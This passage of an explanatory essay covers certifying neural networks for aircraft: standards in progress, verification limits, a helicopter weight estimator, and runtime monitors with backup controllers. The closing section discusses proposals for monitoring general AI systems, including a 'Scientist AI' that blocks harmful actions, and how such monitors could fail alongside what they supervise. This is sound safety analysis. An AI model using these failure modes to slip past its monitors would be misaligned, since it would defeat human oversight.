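Engineers can replace the undefined condition with one they can define. Local robustness covers small changes to particular photographs. A more ambitious property could cover every image that a simulator produces as the aircraft's position, the weather and the light vary. The simulator supplies the true angle, so the property is exact. But the proof would cover only simulated images. Applying it to a real aircraft requires the assumption that these images are close enough to what a real camera records. That is an assumption about the world, so it belongs in Jackson's W.

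The weight of a helicopter is an intermediate case. It is a definite physical quantity, so engineers can compare an estimate with the recorded weight for a past flight. But Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, found no obvious formula for calculating weight from flight data. They could therefore specify only how accurate the estimates must be on average, not the right output for a given input.

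### Proving less than the whole function

A safety property can be much shorter than a full specification. The motorway network has 84 inputs describing the car, its neighbours and the road, and nobody could list the best manoeuvre for every combination, but the rule against moving into a neighbouring car takes one sentence. The conditions that Teuber and colleagues derived for collision avoidance are longer, but still far shorter than a table of advisories for every encounter. For the five smaller motorway networks, the verifier took between five seconds and just under four hours to find the highest possible speed. For the largest, it could not find that maximum in the time allowed, but it proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second.

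Engineers can also use a verifier to find inputs that produce unwanted behaviour, as was done for property φ8 on an ACAS Xu network, although they can't locate that behaviour in the weights. This only works if the behaviour violates a written property. For example, if no property covers operation on the ground, the verifier won't detect that a network closes the fuel valve there.

Testing a network on very many cases takes little computing time. Valot and colleagues require their helicopter network to run in less than a millisecond on an aircraft computer, and at that speed a million cases take under 17 minutes. Getting the right answers to check the outputs against is harder. The lookup table supplies them for ACAS Xu, but each test of the helicopter network needs a flight with a known weight, and somebody must measure or label each real photograph of a runway.

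Tests and simulations depend on chosen criteria too. The ACAS Xu simulations relied on a definition of a near mid-air collision, and a test of the weight estimator needs a limit on the error. An engineer who distrusts a proof because the property may be wrong has the same reason to distrust the pass mark of a test. Unlike a successful proof, though, a simulation shows people behaviour, so they may notice something strange that no criterion covers, such as the turn back towards the intruder in the tail chase.

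### What aviation guidance requires instead

EASA replaces the missing links with learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers all the planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The network must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and generalise, meaning it must also perform well on data its developers used for neither training nor testing.

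Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code, then up through tests to the finished system. EASA adds another V in front of it to make a W. In the first V, engineers write requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which comprises the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs. They then collect and check the data, train the network, and verify it on the computers where they trained it. In the second V, they turn the trained network into avionics software under DO-178C and verify it on the aircraft's computer.

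The requirements start with an operational design domain, which states the conditions in which the network is meant to work. It partly replaces the input conditions in ordinary requirements. For a runway camera, it might include kinds of runway, weather and light. For a network with physical inputs, it can be a list of ranges.

Developers must also set requirements that define what makes a data set complete, accurate and correctly labelled for the operational design domain. They check the data against these requirements and record how each version of the network was produced. If somebody later finds a batch of wrong labels, the developers can use this record to identify the networks trained on it, but not to determine which of those networks' outputs are wrong because of it.

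Statistical limits replace many statements about individual outputs. Applicants must choose performance measures, test the network on data not used in training, give a numerical bound on how well it generalises, and show that it is robust to small disturbances in its inputs. These objectives are hard to turn into working methods, so EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, on representative data, generalisation and robustness. EASA says the project's first findings contributed to its 2024 guidance.

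Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and will not accept machine learning in any item at Level A or B. This would exclude the runway system, which Paul and colleagues assign to Level A.

The FAA has started with individual projects rather than general guidance. Collins Aerospace chose its cruise-level function as a trial because it only advises the pilot and belongs to Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence would satisfy the regulations. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which it uses to settle new certification questions case by case. So a neural network can have an accepted route to approval without general rules,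 at least where a wrong answer does little harm.

### The rules in December 2026

As of December 2026, applicants still work mainly from drafts, proposals and individual agreements. The main draft standard is ED-324, which the European standards body EUROCAE is writing with SAE International. SAE will publish it as ARP6983. It adopts the W-shaped process and is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software.

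EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that the draft was open for public comment in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Neither organization appears to have announced its publication by early December. The working group expects to publish a companion document on use cases in mid-2027.

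According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B. They also report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the network that flies. The FAA has listed characteristics for which applicants should set requirements, including expected error, confidence in that figure, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs.

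EASA is also writing rules, and in November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal is a general framework, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply it to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

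In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends its technical guidance to two harder cases: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and operations with no human present. The comment period ended on 12 August.

In the United States, the FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work between September 2021 and September 2024 on applications that include autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and concludes that safe use in critical systems will need significant advances in both. These research recommendations do not change what an applicant must do.

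### A helicopter weight estimator

Valot and colleagues take an estimator of helicopter weight through the W-shaped process, from requirements to tests on avionics hardware. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so crews add up the weights of the empty aircraft, people, fuel and load, using deliberately pessimistic figures. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and help engineers calculate how fast parts wear out. The researchers assume that the estimator belongs to Level C.

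The network estimates the weight during take-off from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power. It receives 25 readings of each, taken twice a second, so its input is 350 numbers. The operational design domain consists of a range for each measurement, and the developers can narrow it where they have little data or the network performs badly. A separate check marks the estimate as invalid when the inputs are outside the domain.

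The main requirements are statistical:

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test data, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Explained variance (R²) on the test data | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error over the whole operational design domain, with 99% confidence | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| R² over the whole operational design domain, with 99% confidence | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

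R² compares the network with a baseline that always estimates the average weight. The baseline scores 0 and a perfect estimator scores 100 percent. Without a requirement on R², a constant guess could meet the limit on average error if most helicopters took off at similar weights.

The last two rows address generalisation. The test data contains 2,110 samples, and another 2,110 would have given slightly different averages. To estimate how different, the researchers resampled their test results at random 10,000 times and recalculated the averages each time. They also calculated that they needed at least 1,811 test samples to be 99 percent confident that the true average error was within 5 percent of the measured one. Both calculations assume that the test flights resemble future ones. If operators fly different missions, the confidence figure no longer applies, even if every measurement stays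 within its range.

Conventional guidance covers the rest of the work well. The program that runs the network is ordinary software with fixed loops, and the developers generated its code from a formal design with a qualified tool. They store the trained weights in a separate data file, with a checksum to detect corruption, so they can retrain the network without changing the program. As a result, the traceable part of the software multiplies and adds, and everything specific to helicopter weight is in the data file.

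The researchers measured accuracy on the trained network and require the deployed version to give identical outputs, so that the measured accuracy applies to it too. In eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and settings, every output on the test data matched to the last bit. The ninth used an instruction that combines a multiplication and an addition, which changed the rounding.

One requirement is close to a formal property. For every possible input, increasing all the numbers by the smallest representable step must change the output by less than 0.001. The researchers checked this on samples of inputs and calculated a 99 percent confidence bound. This is reasonable evidence that large changes are rare, but it doesn't prove that the requirement holds for every input. They did use a formal method to prove another requirement, that no intermediate value in the network's calculation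 leaves its permitted range. This rules out numerical overflow, but it is the project's only formal proof, and it doesn't address whether the estimated weight is right.

### Choosing the property

The average error of 1.9 percent is well below the 3 percent limit, but Valot and colleagues state that limit without deriving it from a hazard. For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 5,000 kg, 1.9 percent is 95 kg. The average error would be 95 kg if the estimates were wrong by 50 kg on 90 flights and by 500 kg on another ten. Whether an error of 500 kg is acceptable on one flight in ten depends on what the crew and other systems do with the estimate.

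The limit also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If the network underestimates the helicopter's weight, a terrain warning system may overestimate how well the helicopter can climb and warn too late. The pessimistic figures crews use today err on the safer side. To keep that advantage, engineers could limit how often the network underestimates the weight by more than a certain amount. They could test this requirement with the same data, but they can't derive it from the guidance.

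The draft ED-324 includes a validation step in which developers show that the requirements for the machine-learning constituent are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose. EASA also suggests questions for authorities, such as what the system should not be used for and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. The second question would have been a good one to ask about MCAS. These questions draw attention to the specification gap, but answering them requires people who know the aircraft and its crews.

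Paul and colleagues use a different framework, the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval. An applicant must argue for three properties. Intent means the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want. Correctness means the implementation has the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the implementation beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

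Innocuity is the hardest to show for a network, because nobody can identify the extra parts. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and require either the network or the systems that receive its output to deal with each one. They conclude that no part of the network can then cause an unacceptable effect. This follows only if the list is complete, and they acknowledge in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems in the real world.

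Their example requirements for the runway network show how easily a gap can remain. The high-level requirement is that the network shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's. The low-level requirement is that the training data shall include all known variations that can affect the output, other than deliberate attacks. Neither mentions the aircraft's distance to the side of the runway centreline, although the network estimates it and the steering depends on it. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline but 20 metres to one side has an angle of zero. A network that reported this angle correctly but got the distance wrong would meet the high-level requirement even if the aircraft was running along the grass.

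## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Engineers could fix the runway requirement by adding the aircraft's distance from the centreline, but they might have missed something else. Alternatively, they could accept that the network's specification is incomplete and write a separate, simple program, called a runtime monitor, that tracks the aircraft. If the aircraft comes within, say, 10 metres of the runway's edge, the monitor disconnects the network, and a conventional controller steers or brakes instead. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

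Collins Aerospace's 2020 slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, argue for monitors because neural networks lack the chain of requirements. With a monitor, the network may still behave unexpectedly, but this shouldn't affect safety. The standards body ASTM has published a standard practice, F3269, for using such monitors to bound the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft.

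### Condition, switch, backup and recovery time

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. A primary controller normally flies the aircraft. It can be a neural network, a complicated conventional program or a human pilot, and it doesn't need to be fully verified. A monitor checks for an imminent violation of a safety condition, and a backup controller always has a safe command ready. In the automatic ground collision avoidance system on fighter aircraft, for example, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up.

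The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose an aircraft must not cross a line on the map, called a geofence. A monitor that waits until the distance to the line is zero acts too late, because an aircraft can't turn on the spot. If it flies level at speed V and banks at an angle φ, the radius of its turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At an invented speed of 600 feet per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 6,500 feet, and the aircraft needs about 17 seconds to turn parallel to the line. At 45 degrees, the radius is about 11,200 feet. An aircraft flying straight at the line must start turning at least that far away, and further still to allow for the time it takes to roll into the bank. With a gentler backup, the monitor has to intervene sooner.

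Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, turn this into an exact rule. Let h be the safety margin, such as the distance to the geofence. Their program repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup took over now, and computes

h_I = the smaller of (the lowest h during the next T seconds) and (h_b after T seconds),

where h_b is zero or more only in states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. As long as h_I is at least zero, the aircraft has a way out. If the backup has full control whenever h_I reaches zero, and the model of the aircraft is accurate, the aircraft never breaks the condition. T has to be long enough for the backup to finish its manoeuvre. A 180-degree turn in the example takes about 34 seconds, so with T set to 20 seconds the program would find no way out even when the line was far away.

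In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once the monitor has switched to it, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Their own design can return control to the network, and it also retrains the network. Other designs change the network's command as little as possible. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a filter that passes a command unchanged if it satisfies the geofence and collision limits, and otherwise substitutes the closest safe command. A second safeguard behind the filter can give control to a human safety pilot.

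Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so even the backup can be unverified. In one case study, the method provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

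### A flight test on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested their monitor, Guardrails, on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It supervised a human pilot, but the method is the same for a network. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. Instead of switching abruptly, Guardrails blended the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β h_I).

As the margin falls from a large value to zero, λ rises from near 0, where the pilot has control, to 1, where the backup has control. The designers choose β, and a larger value lets the pilot keep control closer to the limit.

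In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor, which is the force on the aircraft in multiples of g. The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or a geofence, but the measured load factor exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, although Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g. In the model used for the proof, limiting the command is enough because the actual load approaches the commanded load without overshooting, but the real aircraft does overshoot. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin or using a more detailed model.

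The overshoots were small, but they are a clear case of a false environment assumption. The proof was valid for the model, but the aircraft still violated the condition. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind.

### A neural network on a Cessna

In 2021, Boeing flew a neural network for collision avoidance on a Cessna 208 in Washington State. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes its design. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and receives eight numbers, including the speeds and headings of both aircraft and the distance to the intruder. It learned from rewards in about a million simulated encounters. The simulation understates what the Cessna can do, for instance by limiting turns to 3 degrees per second when the aircraft can turn at 5, so that the real aircraft should be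 able to follow any path the network chooses.

A program runs the network repeatedly in the simulation to build a path of 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart, which the aircraft's existing controller then follows. Building the path takes less than 60 milliseconds. The path is easier to monitor than single advisories, because a monitor can examine up to 400 seconds of planned flight before the aircraft begins the manoeuvre.

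In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably unavoidable. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network can't be used without a safety layer.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines a runtime monitor that Collins Aerospace built. After an alert, the network and a backup planner each propose a path. The monitor predicts where the intruder will go and where the aircraft would go under each plan, assesses the results, and selects a plan. The test scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Neither publication gives results from the flights, so the 98 percent figure describes the network in simulation without its monitor.

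Engineers also used the verifier Marabou to check properties of this network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away when both aircraft are flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A monitor that predicts both paths could reject such a plan even if nobody had written a property about oncoming intruders. At the minimum distance, however, the backup might have too little time left.

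### Why a monitor's perfection multiplies

Rushby suggested monitoring system-level safety requirements in flight to protect against wrong software requirements. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains how much reliability such a monitor can add. Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs to find how often both will fail. Experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail in the same difficult situations, so two programs that each fail once in a thousand cases may fail together far more often than once in a million.

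A very simple monitor, though, may have no faults at all. Whether it is perfect is a fact about the whole monitor and doesn't vary from one encounter to the next. So if we know the probability that the monitor is imperfect, a failure of the main system in a particular encounter tells us nothing more about it. Let f be the rate at which the main system fails dangerously, and p the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Then

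rate of undetected failures ≤ f × p.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor misses every failure. It resembles Rushby's bound for a single program, but its two factors come from different components.

In practice, nobody knows f and p exactly, and the estimates have to be independent too. If the main system fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, assessors may reasonably lose confidence in the monitor as well. The two components may also share a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term M for failures due to shared parts:

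rate of undetected failures ≤ M + f × p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect. The product is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If faults in a shared sensor defeat both the network and the monitor 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Even a monitor certain to be perfect would only reduce the total to 10⁻⁶. Giving the monitor its own sensor would reduce it much more.

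Littlewood and Rushby regard one in a thousand as a modest claim for a simple monitor that engineers have formally verified or generated automatically from a formal property. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a component that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning any failures would be extremely rare.

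According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidance already suggests that a Level A system can combine a main component developed to Level C with a monitor developed to Level A. This could matter a great deal for neural networks, since the first edition of the draft machine-learning standard will cover only Levels C and D. The applicant would still have to show that the monitor and backup can prevent the catastrophe by themselves.

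The bound counts only failures that the monitor doesn't detect. After an alarm, other systems stop using the main system's output, so a malfunction becomes a loss of function, and something else has to take over. For a fuel system, that may be a crew following a checklist. In a close encounter between two aircraft, losing collision avoidance is itself dangerous, so the overall risk also includes the chance that the backup fails or starts too late.

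### Comparing a network with a complete reference

Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets pair a network with a table that overrides its known errors. The method checks whether the network agrees with a reference policy, not whether it meets a safety condition. The reference is the original lookup table for HorizontalCAS or its vertical counterpart. The developers train the network on every entry because it has to memorise the table rather than generalise to unseen entries.

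Each horizontal network covers 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings, for a total of 53,792 entries. Each vertical network covers 4,053,465 entries. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point, then looks it up in the table of errors.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries compared | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
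| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the table of errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The full ACAS Xu table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but one current flight management computer has 512 MB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the errors would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes). Computing an advisory takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system needs only one per second.

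A worse network would need a larger table of errors, but the combined system would be just as accurate at the grid points. Rounding can cause errors between those points. If the 41 directions are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 50,000 feet, that is about 3,900 feet to one side. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 avoided this problem by using verifiers to check whole regions between grid values, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of τ.

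The new horizontal system is also limited because both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu standard would have about 1.2 billion entries per network, more than 20,000 times as many, so the memory figures don't apply to a real product. The method also suits only networks that have a complete reference to copy, which the runway network lacks.

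### When the condition is wrong

A monitor has a specification too, so there is still a gap between what engineers wrote and what they wanted, but it is easier to examine. Engineers can review the monitor in the runway example without looking through the training images or explaining the network's weights. They have to decide whether 10 metres is enough and whether the brakes can stop the aircraft in that distance.

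Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the condition a monitor checks from the safety analysis of the whole system, because the mistake is often in the software's own requirements. Their example is an Airbus A340 that had a fuel emergency in 2005, when the tanks feeding two of its engines ran empty while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers were responsible for moving the fuel. The one in charge gave correct commands, but it had a fault that kept the commands from reaching the pumps.

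The aircraft had an independent monitor for low fuel, but another computer discarded its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. This would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

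On American Airlines flight 903, in May 1997, a monitor made an emergency worse. The Airbus A300 had stalled, and the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor checked a data connection for faults by looking for implausible readings, including any roll rate above 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor had worked as specified, so a proof of its code would have been valid.

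A wrong condition also undermines the multiplication. Littlewood and Rushby don't count it as an imperfection of the monitor, because a condition is only an indirect sign of danger and may be reliable in one situation but not in another. Fast rolling is a reasonable sign of faulty data in normal flight but a poor one in a stall. An unusual situation could therefore make a network fail and the monitor's condition misleading at the same time, so the failures would no longer be independent.

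Faulty sensors can have the same effect. A monitor that read the same angle-of-attack sensor as MCAS would have received the same false readings. Cofer's diagram of the Cessna system shows only one source for the intruder's position, ADS-B, the signal in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. If an intruder broadcast a wrong position, the network, the backup planner and the monitor could all rely on it.

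False alarms need their own bound. Only the monitor can cause them, so their rate is at most

M′ + f′ × p′,

where M′ covers shared parts, p′ is the probability that the monitor has a fault of this kind, and f′ is how often such a fault produces an alarm. The main system's reliability doesn't appear in the formula and can't make up for a poor monitor. If a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that p′ may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing has shown that f′ is small. For the fuel monitor, where an alarm would only send the crew to a checklist, a much weaker claim would do.

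Even a justified intervention can have side effects. When the F-16's pilot pushed against an altitude limit, control shifted back and forth between pilot and backup, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. A controller that adapts during flight may also counteract the monitor's corrections. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) presents a design for drones that avoids such harmful interactions.

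### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees like these for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of serious harm. The first two components correspond to W and R in Jackson's scheme.

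The best argument for the proposal is that a very capable system may encounter situations its testers never imagined, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model. Since a small, trusted program can check the proof, people could also leave most of the work to powerful AI systems they don't trust, and concentrate on reviewing the world model and the specification.

Critics reply that these are the hardest parts. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to models, not to the world, and that for threats such as engineered diseases nobody has an adequate model or the data it would need. Better AI can speed up the search for proofs, but it can't replace the missing measurements. The specification is also a problem, because "do no serious harm to people" is harder to formalise than "stay 500 feet apart".

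Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They answer that a world model can include a range of possibilities where people are uncertain, and the guarantee holds if the truth lies within that range. A system with a limited task also needs only a limited specification, and AI can help people write and criticise both the model and the specification. An explicit model at least lets outsiders see what the guarantee assumes.

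This answer is convincing for a problem like collision avoidance, which a few numbers can describe. If Boeing's assessment of MCAS had included a realistic range of pilot reactions, it might well have exposed the danger. For a general-purpose assistant, a model cautious enough to be true might allow so many outcomes that nobody could prove any useful action safe. A wide range also doesn't help with something nobody thought to include, such as the restart that brought a failed accelerometer back into use on the Boeing 777.

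Since 2024, AI has made verifiers easier to build, as the competition tool vibecheck showed, but better tools have not improved the specification in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which still includes the mistaken property φ2.

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, has moved towards something closer to a runtime monitor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", trained to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One use would be to estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and to block the action if the probability is too high. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

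A large learned model used as a monitor could judge situations for which nobody has equations of motion. But Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication of probabilities depends on a monitor simple enough to be perfect, and a large learned model is not. If the monitor learned from much the same data as the system it supervises, the two could also fail in the same situations.
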